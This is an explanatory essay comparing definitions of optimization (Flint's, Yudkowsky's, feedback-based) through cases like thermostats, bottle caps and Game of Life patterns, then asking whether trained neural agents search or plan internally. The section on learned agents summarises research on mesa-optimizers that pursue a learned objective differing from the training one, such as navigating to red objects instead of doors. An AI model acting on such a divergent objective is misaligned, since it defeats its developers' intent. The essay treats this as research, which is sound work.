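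A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. To retarget the ball alone, someone would have to reshape the valley. Turning a thermostat's dial retargets it easily, and one commenter noted that tampering with the sensor works too. If the sensor reads five degrees low, a thermostat set to 20 will hold the room near 25. Flint suggests that retargetability may bring us close to the concept of an agent. It is also useful in practice because it lets people point a system at their own goals.

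### Neither surprise nor a sensor

Flint names two differences between his definition and Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky infers a mind's power from a part of the world it has already worked on, while Flint studies the whole system and doesn't assume that it divides into a mind and its surroundings. Flint also identifies optimization by its robustness, while Yudkowsky uses the improbability of the result. Thirty coins that all land heads get a high score from Yudkowsky's formula, but the result isn't robust, because a coin that someone turns over stays tails.

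Flint's definition has more in common with the feedback-based one. The gradient-descent program calculates the slope at its current estimate, so an error in the estimate determines the next correction. The builders see that a wall is missing. In both cases the system recovers because information about its state affects what it does next. The ball rolls down because of the slope beneath it, with no sensor or signal about where the bottom is. It meets Flint's definition but not the strict version of the feedback-based one. The heater that takes a reading once an hour and overcorrects has a feedback loop, but it does not meet Flint's definition because it drives the room further and further from its setting.

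The theories of goal-directedness that Bedau reviewed had nearly the same form as Flint's definition, and philosophers kept adding conditions to exclude the marble in a bowl. Flint counts the marble as a weak case of optimization, so he doesn't have to define a signal. But his verdicts depend on which perturbations one considers. The heater with the outdoor sensor recovers from a change in the weather but not from an open window, so calling it robust tells us little unless we specify the perturbation.

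### Smaller by what measure?

The target set has to be smaller than the basin, but "smaller" has no single meaning for sets of physical states. The least demanding reading is that every target state lies in the basin and at least one state in the basin isn't a target. This requires no measurement, but one commenter asked whether a system would still count if its target set left out only one state. Flint evidently wants a stricter condition. He says the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because the disordered states it moves toward make up almost all the states it could be in.

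Another commenter showed that the basin is easy to inflate. A switch that always ends up at 1, whichever of its two positions it starts in, has a basin of two states and a target set of one. If the description also includes ten irrelevant bits that reset to zero at every step, the basin grows to 2,048 states and the target set still has one, although the switch itself is unchanged.

A probability distribution over the basin would give "smaller" a definite meaning. The reduction in bits would then be −log₂ P(target set), which is Yudkowsky's formula with outcomes ranked only as on target or off target. Flint therefore doesn't need a baseline to describe how a system recovers, but he needs something very like one to say that its target is small.

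Some systems have no suitable target set. A commenter imagined a highly capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and stops caring once something disturbs it. Its basin and its target set are the same, so it doesn't qualify, even if it guards the board well. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final target, because there is always a faster speed to try for. Several commenters proposed replacing the target set with a utility function and keeping the perturbations. This covers the traveler and allows for states that are merely better than others.

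### Solving the problem in one step

The most discussed objection concerned programs that don't improve an answer gradually. To minimize (x − 3)², a program can calculate the slope, 2x − 6, set it to zero, solve for x, output 3 and stop. It never has a running estimate to overwrite, and if someone changes the answer afterwards, the program doesn't correct it. A program that tests many candidates in parallel and picks the best raises the same difficulty. The commenter who made the objection thought the definition was wrong to require time, since the problem of finding a function's lowest point doesn't involve time.

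One commenter replied that the state could include the contents of the computer's memory. The location reserved for the answer could contain anything at the start and contains 3 at the end, so many starting states lead to one end state. The objector answered that this makes every deterministic program with an output an optimizer, including one that simply prints 3. The commenter more or less accepted this, but the objector still expected a good definition to explain why the equation solver is an optimizer in a much stronger sense than the program that prints 3.

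Unlike the other program, the solver will also find the lowest point of a function whose answer nobody knew in advance. Retargetability doesn't explain this difference, because changing one digit makes either program write 5. If we try to account for it by treating the function as part of the starting state, each function has its own correct answer and the system no longer converges on one small target set. Another participant preferred to keep "optimizer" for things that improve step by step and call the solver a "maximizer". This is consistent, but it excludes much of what computer scientists call optimization.

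### Patterns in the Game of Life

In 2021 the AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to define robustness and retargetability precisely in Conway's Game of Life. The game consists of a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Nothing in these rules separates an agent from its environment, which makes the game a good setting for Flint's ideas.

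Krakovna and Kumar represent the agent as a finite pattern of live cells and its environment as a second pattern, the context. They paste the agent into the context with a one-cell margin of dead cells around it. The agent is robust for a property within a set of contexts if the game eventually reaches a board with that property from every context in the set. Its basin of attraction is the largest such set. Flint interferes after the game has started, whereas Krakovna and Kumar put later disturbances in the context, for example a glider (a small pattern that moves diagonally) on course to hit the agent.

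Their counterpart to the ball in a valley is an eater, a pattern that absorbs gliders arriving along a certain path and ends up alone on the board. Their examples of retargetability are a glider gun, which they can rotate to fire into any of four quadrants, and a computer built inside the game, whose target depends on its input tape. The computer led them to suspect a conflict between retargetability and robustness. If a small change to the tape gives the computer a new target, the computer isn't robust to contexts that happen to make that change.

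They also had to withdraw their claim that the empty board is an optimizing system. They had counted it as one because one or two live cells added to it die at once and leave it empty again. Then they realized that stray cells in the empty space around any finite pattern die in the same way, so every finite pattern would qualify. One commenter accepted this result and suggested treating the empty region as a separate optimizing system, because it has no contact with the pattern before the stray cells die.

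The block, a square of four live cells, shows how much depends on the choice of perturbation. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to a bottle cap, which merely stays where it is. Yet if someone kills any one of its cells, the block is whole again a step later, because the dead cell has exactly three live neighbors. It isn't robust to an extra live cell beside it. According to a commenter who knew the game well, most patterns disintegrate after almost any change, and it was an open problem whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell. (The empty board does, but presumably nobody had that in mind.)

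Krakovna and Kumar did not define the sizes of their sets. They considered counting the boards in a set, counting live cells and using the length of the shortest program that describes the set, but found no clearly correct choice. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) measures recovery in Lenia, another grid-based world in which some patterns maintain themselves like small creatures. The study blocks out parts of a creature and records the fraction of these disturbances from which it recovers. This measures only part of the basin, which is the set of all shapes from which the creature returns to something near its usual form. A creature that does well might still fail to recover from other kinds of damage.

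### Many states into few

Flint describes an optimizing system as physically closed, but a closed system as a whole can't go from many exact states to few. Daniel C, who worked with Aram Ebtekar on the thermodynamics of computation, explained why in December 2025. The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system always lead to two different later states. Flint suggests a time limit for systems that eventually run down, but that doesn't help here, because the number of exact states can't shrink even briefly.

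Only part of a system can converge, and Daniel C distinguishes three ways for an agent to make this happen. Suppose the agent wants a switch at 0, and the switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The agent can force the switch to 0 and release heat into the surroundings, as in Yudkowsky's example. If it has a blank memory bit, it can swap the values of the bit and the switch, which puts the switch at 0 and stores its old position in memory. If its memory already matches the switch, it can flip the switch only when the memory is 1, which leaves the switch at 0 without adding entropy anywhere. The memory and switch together have one bit of entropy both before and after.

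This repairs Flint's definition if the target concerns only some features of the system, such as the position of the ball but not the heat it leaves in the ground. But someone then has to choose those features. Daniel C also divides the world into an agent, the part the agent optimizes, and everything else, which is the kind of division Flint wanted to avoid.

### Attractors that seem uninteresting

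A commenter asked Flint whether a metal bar is an optimizer, since it comes to an even temperature from almost any uneven one. *Defining optimization* accepts this sort of consequence. It acknowledges that people care about optimization because it seems unusual or impressive, which very simple attractors are not, but it still counts them and treats agents as the more interesting class. In his *draft introduction to optimization*, Altair guesses that solar flares probably qualify too. The two sources aren't independent, since Altair says in *About this wiki* that he was writing all of Dovetail's wiki himself. He starts with optimization in general because he expects agents to be easier to understand once researchers agree on a framework for it.

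The reviewer of Flint's essay thinks this is the wrong place to start for understanding the risks of AI. Bacteria spread infection and runaway warming raises the temperature, so a theory of "optimization risks" would group pandemics and climate change with dangerous AI, although they need very different solutions. The reviewer thinks the theory leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

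Flint could answer that this is a matter of having a broad basin. A robot that gets the ball past barriers it had no information about has a basin that includes many valley shapes, while the basin of the ball alone includes only a few. But bacteria also thrive in a wide range of surroundings, so a broad basin would not by itself put a pandemic and an AI system in different categories.

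## Which definitions count thermostats, rocks and bottle caps as optimizers?

People agree on what a bottle cap does, so a disagreement over whether it is an optimizer must come from the definition or from how someone describes the case. The table applies the three definitions to seven cases. It gives an outcome for each case because the same object can count as an optimizer for one outcome but not another. The feedback column uses the strict reading, which requires a signal about the metric to return to the system and change what it does. The recovery column uses Flint's definition.

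| Case | Outcome in question | Surprise-based | Feedback-based | Recovery-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room near 20 degrees | Yes, unless the weather would have done the same | Yes | Yes |
| Rock | Staying in one piece | No compared with an ordinary rock, yes compared with scattered grains | No | No |
| Bottle cap | Water staying in the bottle | Yes compared with an open bottle | No | No |
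| Liver | Its owner's high bank balance | Yes compared with a man who has no liver | No | Yes for the man and the economy together; no separate verdict on the liver |
| Tree | Growing to full size | Yes compared with random arrangements of atoms, hardly compared with a healthy seedling | Partly | Yes |
| Billiard balls | An arrangement named beforehand | No more than chance | No | No |
| Satellite | Staying in one particular orbit | No compared with a satellite already in that orbit | No | No, unless it has thrusters to correct its course |

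### The thermostat

All three definitions count the thermostat, but its surprise score also depends heavily on the baseline and the metric. Suppose the thermostat controls both a heater and an air conditioner. Without them, every room temperature from 0 to 32 degrees would be equally likely. The thermostat keeps the room within half a degree of 20, and the metric treats every temperature in that range as equally good. The range is one degree wide, so its baseline probability is 1/32 and one reading scores 5 bits.

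The same thermostat behavior can get different scores, depending on how the room's temperature would have changed without the thermostat. Suppose someone takes a reading every hour for a day, and all 24 are within the range. If the readings would have been independent without the thermostat, the baseline probability is (1/32)²⁴ and the score is 120 bits. If the room would have stayed at a single temperature all day, the score is still 5 bits, because the first reading determines the rest. If the temperature would have jumped to a new random value every six hours, the score is 20 bits. Taking a reading every minute would give 7,200 bits under independence, but real rooms don't change temperature that quickly.

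A LessWrong commenter credits John Wentworth with the idea that one could equally say the environment optimizes the thermostat, because where one draws the boundary around an agent is arbitrary. The earlier example of a heater with a gain of 9 gives this idea some support, because the room restores the heater's output just as the heater restores the room's temperature. On a night when the room would settle at 10 degrees without heating, the heater adds 9 degrees. If someone turns the heater up by hand for an hour and then lets go, the sensor detects that the room is too warm, and the output returns to 9.

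This isn't a problem for Flint's definition, which applies to the whole system and doesn't require identifying which part optimizes the other. But the two descriptions aren't equally useful. On the colder night, when the room would settle at 2 degrees without heating, the heated room is only 0.8 degrees cooler than before, while the heater's output rises from 9 degrees to 16.2. Expecting the loop to hold the temperature steady therefore gives better predictions when the weather changes than expecting it to hold the heater's output steady.

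Another LessWrong writer imagines a website that does the thermostat's calculation. A visitor types in the temperature, and the page displays a setting for the heater. The website seems much less like an agent than the thermostat does. Under the feedback-based definition, whether this counts as optimization depends on someone then adjusting the heater. If the visitor always does, she completes the feedback loop, and the room stays warm as it would with a thermostat.

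### The rock

Suppose a rock on a beach has a 99.9 percent chance of still being in one piece tomorrow. If it is, it scores about 0.0014 bits. Another baseline treats the rock as a thousand grains, each equally likely to be in any of a million rock-sized places on the beach. The chance that all of them are in the rock's actual place is then one in 10^6000, which gives a score of nearly 20,000 bits. Counting atoms instead of grains would make the score far higher. Both calculations are correct, but the second would give a high score to any solid object.

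Demski's comment under Kaj_Sotala's post implied that the rock meets the feedback-based definition only on a loose reading. The rock doesn't repair itself in response to feedback about whether it is intact.

Flint mentions a rock on a beach in *The ground of optimization*. Chemical bonds hold the rock together, so it stays within the set of configurations in which it is whole, but it doesn't move into that set from a wider one. A broken rock doesn't reassemble, and a rock that someone carries down the beach doesn't return.

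If the outcome is temperature, a rock does meet Flint's definition, as a metal bar does, because a hot rock cools to the temperature of the air around it. The claim that a rock is not an optimizing system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which state the rock doesn't return to.

### The bottle cap

In 2018, Daniel Filan used a bottle cap to argue against a family of definitions in which he included Yudkowsky's. His later post *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the view he opposed. On that view, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal has a higher value than it would if the system didn't exist or its parts were randomly scrambled. A bottle cap keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, so it seems to optimize for keeping the water in the bottle. Filan thought this was wrong because the cap is just a rigid object, and the optimizer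 was whoever designed it to keep water in.

If an open bottle has a 1 in 64 chance of still being full after a month, a cap that keeps it full scores 6 bits. If the baseline instead treats every arrangement of water molecules in the room as equally likely, the cap on a one-liter bottle in a 30,000-liter room scores about 15 bits per molecule, or roughly 5 × 10²⁶ bits in total, which is more than any chess program will ever score.

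Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* adds a condition that isn't in the formula. One should treat something as an optimizer only if no better description makes talk of optimization unnecessary. If we know that a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads predicts nothing more. Similarly, "a rigid object that covers the opening" explains everything a bottle cap does. Filan acknowledged that the cap therefore fails Yudkowsky's full definition, and he didn't consider it a very compelling counterexample.

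He was still uncomfortable with the answer, because a system might pursue a goal badly and in complicated ways, yet be easy to predict from its source code. Such a system would seem to be an optimizer even though someone with the code could predict it without thinking of it as one. *Measuring Optimization Power* accepts that the condition depends on the observer, and that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human from the workings of the brain. The same problem arises with a thermostat. A resident who keeps opening windows can't predict when the heater will come on, but she can predict that the room will return to 20 degrees, so thinking of a target helps her. An engineer with the wiring diagram and a record of when the windows were open can predict the heater's behavior without thinking of a target.

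One commenter on Filan's essay proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two possible behaviors, and link its behavior to what it senses in a way that tends to improve some objective. This is close to the feedback-based definition, and it excludes a bottle cap, which senses nothing and has only one behavior.

Flint doesn't count a bottle cap as an optimizer because the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. He takes both to be the configurations with all the water inside the bottle. He regards this as equivalent to saying that a water molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in.

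A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under Flint's essay, objected that Flint had simply chosen a basin equal to the target. She imagined a special cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually end up inside. With Flint's choice of basin, this bottle would fail too, even though it collects water from the whole room. (A real cap like this would need to release entropy somewhere else.)

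The fix is to let the system's behavior determine the basin, as Krakovna and Kumar do in the Game of Life. For the special cap, the basin then includes arrangements with water all over the room. For an ordinary cap, it includes only arrangements with the water already inside the bottle. This makes Flint's answer work, and for a better reason than the cap's simplicity, because an ordinary cap keeps water in the bottle but can't return water that has spilled.

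*Defining optimization* also says that people wouldn't usually call the cap an optimizer or the capped bottle an optimizing system. But as with the rock, the answer depends on which outcome we consider. If someone shakes the bottle and puts it down, the water settles until its surface is level. For that outcome, the bottle is an optimizing system of the same weak kind as a ball in a valley.

Another commenter on Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with mechanical arms, determined to stay on its bottle. The commenter thought it was an optimizer because it would stay on in many more circumstances than an ordinary cap, including when people try to remove it. Somebody else asked how to count or weight the circumstances, since a boulder does better than a person at some realistic tasks, such as staying in one place during a storm. Counting circumstances therefore requires something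 like a baseline, this time over the challenges the system might face.

### The liver

Filan's second example is his own liver, which is too complicated for the reply that a simple description is enough. Without his liver, he would be dead and earning nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. His liver therefore seems to be optimizing his bank balance very well, which is absurd.

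If we score a part by comparing the actual result with what would happen without that part, every necessary part gets credit for the whole result. Suppose a man without a working liver would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending the year with as much money as he actually has. His liver then scores 10 bits. If he would have the same chance without a heart, his heart also scores 10 bits, and the air he breathes might too.

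This is a serious objection to using the formula alone to identify optimizers. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's full account, which requires the supposed goal to improve predictions. Livers function in much the same way in babies, retired people and people who are bankrupt, which we would predict if the liver's goal were to keep the body healthy, but not if it were to keep the bank balance high. One commenter on Filan's essay similarly suggested that the liver affects the bank account only through its effects on health and is better thought of as optimizing health.

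Flint replied that the liver is only a necessary part of a larger optimizing system, but this answered a different question from the one Filan had in mind. Filan commented that a liver clearly should count as an optimizer, since it reliably performs various tasks and helps keep the body in a steady condition. He denied that it optimizes income. Flint's definition doesn't apply to the parts of a system separately, so it can't be used to show that the liver optimizes the body's condition but not income.

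Disturbances can provide the missing distinction. If someone steals $1,000 from the man, he may work overtime to replace it, but his liver does nothing to recover it. Bostock's measure compares what happens when a system can respond with what happens when its response is held fixed, so the liver scores about zero here. But if the man's blood sugar falls, his liver releases more glucose, and holding its output fixed would make the fall worse. The strict feedback-based definition leads to the same conclusions. A change in income might affect how much the man drinks and so what his liver does, but the liver's response would not restore his income.

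### The Go player

The bottle cap and liver examples suggest that something can improve an outcome without optimizing for it. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* argues that something can also optimize for an outcome without improving it. Frankfurt cases come from moral philosophy. In Filan's version, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does. She doesn't know that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she would have shot Bob whatever she decided.

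Filan then imagines playing Go, thinking ahead and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays very badly or disappears. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win. He isn't trying to lose, so a definition that compares the result with what would happen without him gives the wrong answer here.

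Suppose Shin would win 99 percent of the time. If the baseline removes only Filan, his win scores about 0.01 bits. If it replaces both players with someone who moves at random and would win one game in a million, the same win scores about 20 bits. The surprise-based definition can therefore give the intended answer only if the baseline also removes Shin, and Filan doesn't know that Shin is there.

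Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the case, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent, since otherwise the game doesn't tend toward a win. This is right about the game as a whole, but a system that includes Shin would also tend toward a win if Filan played at random until Shin took over. To see that Filan is optimizing, we have to look at how he responds to his opponent's moves.

One commenter doubted the counterexample, arguing that if Filan only wanted his side to win, he would be optimizing poorly by not handing over to Shin. That seems a fair judgment of his results, but a player can try to win and still be wrong about the best way to do it. The commenter acknowledged that it is hard to allow for such mistakes without knowing what the player believes.

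### Trees, billiard balls and satellites

Flint considers a tree in a sealed region 100 meters on each side. Almost every arrangement of the region's atoms would be a hazy gas, so a full-grown tree gets an enormous surprise score if all arrangements are equally likely. The score is small if the baseline is instead what a healthy seedling in good soil usually becomes. The tree clearly meets Flint's definition, since it can grow a new trunk even after being cut down at the base. The strict feedback-based definition is harder to apply. A shoot that bends toward the light changes how much light it receives, which is feedback, but the tree doesn't need to measure how far it is from full size, because the physics of moving sugars up and down the trunk helps limit its growth.

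Flint says that moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because if someone shifts one of them, they all come to rest in different places. Their final positions do change, but the balls always stop, however fast they were moving, so they converge if the target is simply that nothing is moving. The Johns Hopkins researcher argued that on a frictionless table with perfectly elastic collisions, the balls would keep bouncing until each fell into a pocket, unless they got into a repeating pattern. The table therefore tends toward having every ball in a pocket if friction counts as an outside disturbance, but not if friction is part of the system.

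Flint also denies that a satellite is an optimizing system, because a satellite that is pushed follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Later in the same essay, however, he uses a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which he describes as a target set that a system stably loops through. This conflicts with his first statement, which is the better one because nearby paths converge to a stable limit cycle, while an idealized satellite stays in whichever orbit the push puts it in.

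A real satellite in low orbit also loses speed to the thin air around it. The Johns Hopkins researcher pointed out that it therefore tends toward becoming burnt debris on the ground, much as a ball tends toward the bottom of a valley. If it has thrusters that correct its course, it tends toward its intended orbit instead. When that orbit is taken as the target state, the thrusters are part of the optimizing system and air resistance is the disturbance, but these roles are reversed when the target state is debris on the ground.

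### Which disagreements are about the concept?

Two people can give the rock zero bits and 20,000 bits without disagreeing about optimization, because they used different baselines. With the same baseline, they would get the same score. Even the do-nothing default in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* depends on who is acting. If someone is holding the cap of an open bottle, doing nothing leaves the bottle open, so they will credit the cap with 6 bits. Someone who finds the bottle already capped will credit the cap with almost none, since doing nothing leaves it closed.

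A disagreement about a baseline can be partly factual. For example, people who disagree about how often an open bottle is still full after a month can test this by leaving some bottles open. But using an open bottle as the comparison is a choice that depends on what they want to know.

People may disagree about the satellite's thrusters and the friction on the billiard table because they draw the system's boundary differently, and about the rock's temperature and the level water because they have different outcomes in mind. In these cases too, they can often agree once they describe the case in the same way.

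People can agree that the bottle cap scores 6 bits compared with an open bottle, receives no signal, and can't bring spilled water back, and still disagree about whether it is an optimizer. It is one under Worley's first phrasing, in which optimization is whatever makes the world more likely to be one way than another, but not under Flint's definition. No further fact about the cap would settle this, because the disagreement is over whether an optimizer must be able to correct a failure or only make one less likely. The ball in a valley raises a different conceptual question, whether the correction has to involve a signal, and the snow-covered planet raises the question of whether a feedback loop without a fixed target is enough.

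Filan thinks a definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm that a system carries out, which adjusting a baseline or a boundary can't achieve. Ideally, the definition would let someone check whether a system optimizes without running it. For example, he recognizes gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, as optimization because he can tell from the algorithm that each step improves the objective a little.

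## Is a learned agent an optimizer if it carries out a fixed policy?

Filan wants to recognize optimization from the algorithm, which is difficult with a neural network because nobody wrote its algorithm. A network turns inputs into outputs using parameters, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts little by little to improve a score. Developers then usually freeze the parameters and use the network. If the frozen network chooses actions, it is a learned agent with a fixed policy, meaning an unchanging rule from observations to actions.

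A fixed policy, like a thermostat's rule, can reach a goal reliably because its actions change with its observations. A trained robot that turns toward a door wherever the door appears will still get there after someone pushes it off course. Some networks also carry activations, the intermediate results of their calculations, from one step to the next. These act as a working memory, so a network can revise a plan without changing its parameters.

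When an agent with a fixed policy does well, the optimization might lie in the training that produced the policy, in the loop between the policy and its environment, or in a search inside the network.

### Training, loop and search

Training is a feedback loop even in the strict sense. The parameters determine the behavior, the behavior earns a score, and the score changes the parameters. Freezing the parameters cuts this loop. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) therefore separate what a system was optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. They point out that after training, an agent's actions no longer depend on the training objective. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to go to doors or to red things, since either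 earns the same training score. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

After training, the agent's actions still change what it observes next, but these observations carry information about the metric only in some tasks. An agent that pushes boxes onto marked squares can still see which boxes are in place, even without a reward. If an agent was instead trained to write letters based on what recipients thought of them a week later, it gets no comparable information once training ends.

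Suppose three agents have learned to reach a door in the same maze within a time limit. An agent moving at random would succeed once in 1,024 tries.

| Agent | Score from the usual start | If someone moves it to another square | If someone blocks its corridor | Feedback loop | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a stored series of moves | 10 bits | Misses the door | Gets stuck | No | No |
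| Looks up a stored direction for its current square | 10 bits | Reaches the door | Gets stuck | Yes | No |
| Compares routes on an internal map that it keeps up to date | 10 bits | Reaches the door | Takes another route | Yes | Yes |

The surprise-based definition counts all three agents equally as optimizers, while the feedback-based definition counts only the two that observe their position. Flint's definition also counts those two if the perturbation is a change of position, but counts only the agent with the map if the perturbation is a blocked corridor.

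Hubinger and colleagues would also count only the agent with the map as an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. The elements can be outputs, plans or policies. They call a learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that produced it the base optimizer. They compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive success and produced humans, who plan for their own aims and may decide not to have children.

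Hubinger and colleagues single out search because a mesa-optimizer computes its behavior from its own objective, so we should expect its behavior in unfamiliar conditions to keep serving that objective, even if it stops serving the one used in training. But they say in a footnote that they are assuming search gives a system coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

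### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to this definition, which he thought covered only half of the subject. His typical example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that builds a candidate solution, gets a score for it, and tries again. It can build any candidate at any time, a candidate's quality doesn't depend on what the algorithm tried before, and only the final output matters. His typical example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path, and every turn affects where it can go next.

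The difference between selection and control also affects how one measures surprise. A selection process has an explicit set of candidates, so an observer can compare its output with a randomly chosen one. A missile, which is a controller, flies only once, so the baseline has to consist of hypothetical flights. Disputes over baselines are therefore mostly about controllers.

Guided missiles can use a simple model of the world to track a target. Demski supposes, without being sure about real missiles, that they calculate their course from formulas and don't search. Such a missile would have no goal in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, even though it represents a target and calculates how to hit it. A chess program is also a controller, since every move in a game counts, but it chooses each move by selection, evaluating many possibilities first. Putting a search inside a controller is the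 best way people know to make it powerful. Demski thinks that controllers start to resemble agents before they contain a search, and that some could be badly misaligned without ever planning.

The nesting also works the other way, because a selection process such as training or evolution often produces the controller. An agent that contains a search can therefore be judged in two ways, by how good its chosen plan is according to its own model and by how well the plan works in the world. The forester with a bad model of tree growth would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

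Demski looks for a sharper criterion to distinguish selection from control but finds none that satisfies him. The best candidate is that only the end result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. His counterexample is evolution, which he regards as selection even though it runs on living organisms. He also considers whether selection and control are two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system. A chess-playing network fits this suggestion, because it is one candidate among many during training and a controller during a game.

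Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, proposed a simpler division in the comments. He separated systems that search internally from systems that behave like optimizers from the outside, using Flint's definition for the second group, and suggested that every system in the first group also belongs to the second. Another commenter objected that a system with a false model of the world might search without optimizing anything in its environment. Shimi answered that the search still pushes the program's own variables toward a solution. This defends his claim for searches that converge, but only if the target of optimization can be inside the computer. It doesn't answer the objection for readers concerned with an agent's effects on its surroundings.

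### What researchers can find inside a network

Reading a trained network's parameters cannot settle whether the network performs search, so researchers rely mainly on probes and interventions. A probe is a small model that learns to predict something, such as a future move, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain enough information to work out the answer, but the network may not use that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's later outputs, even though the task needs no planning.

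Researchers can intervene on a network by changing its activations and recording what happens to the output. This can show that a representation of a future move affects the present move, but it doesn't by itself show how the representation arose. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, therefore separates information about possible futures, the computation that constructs it, and its influence on the choice, each of which needs its own evidence. Even with evidence for all three, a network that evaluated only one option would not meet the internal-search definition.

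### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network takes in one board and rates the possible moves in a single pass. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, assuming that simple rules of thumb wouldn't be enough to solve them.

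For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board that changed the strong network's preferred move but barely affected the weak one. They then ran the strong network on the original board, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered board. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the player's piece would land two turns later, after the opponent's reply, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 13. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square of the first move, replacing the activations for the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50 percent into 37. A probe on the trained network predicted the later move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy.

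This is good evidence of look-ahead on difficult puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it does consider several lines and uses information from up to seven moves ahead, though this look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the earlier tests to puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", and concludes that learned priors (roughly, habits from training) override the look-ahead. If so, a network can contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still choose its move on other grounds.

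### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence for search is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

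Their probes decoded the direction in which the agent would next push a box from each square. Together, these directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a promising route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

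To test whether the plans mattered, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations so that the agent represented the short route as one it would never take. Alterations at the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 percent of cases, against 27.8 percent for alterations based on random probes. In levels where a box had a short and a long route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent. Each type had 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

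Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the algorithm in a similar network. Certain groups of activations, one for each direction, store the planned path. The connections between them extend the path one square at a time and encode how each move changes a position. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it. Where paths conflict, the more strongly activated one suppresses the others. Erasing the contents of the 59 channels that store paths reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while erasing 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. When the same number of path channels, 37 chosen at random, were erased, the rate still fell by 41.3 percent.

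This network extends, rejects and replaces candidate paths, so it is searching in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether it explicitly represents an objective. Some of its activations mark the locations of the targets, and a path's strength determines whether it survives, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't describe a separate function that scores complete plans. A strict reading of the internal-search definition might therefore exclude one of the best-understood examples of learned planning, and that seems a reason to read the definition less strictly.

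### Planning in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To write a rhyming couplet well, it helps to know how the second line will end before starting it. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" in advance as a rhyme for "grab it" and wrote a line that led up to it. Changing that representation changed both the last word and the words before it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting, within a single line.

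Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if a representation causes it both to produce a later word and to prepare for that word. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and suppressing its representation of the coming noun made "an" less likely. When the researchers promoted a new rhyme in couplets, the larger models switched to it about 40 percent of the time. But the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had, so Hanna and Ameisen found little planning there by their definition.

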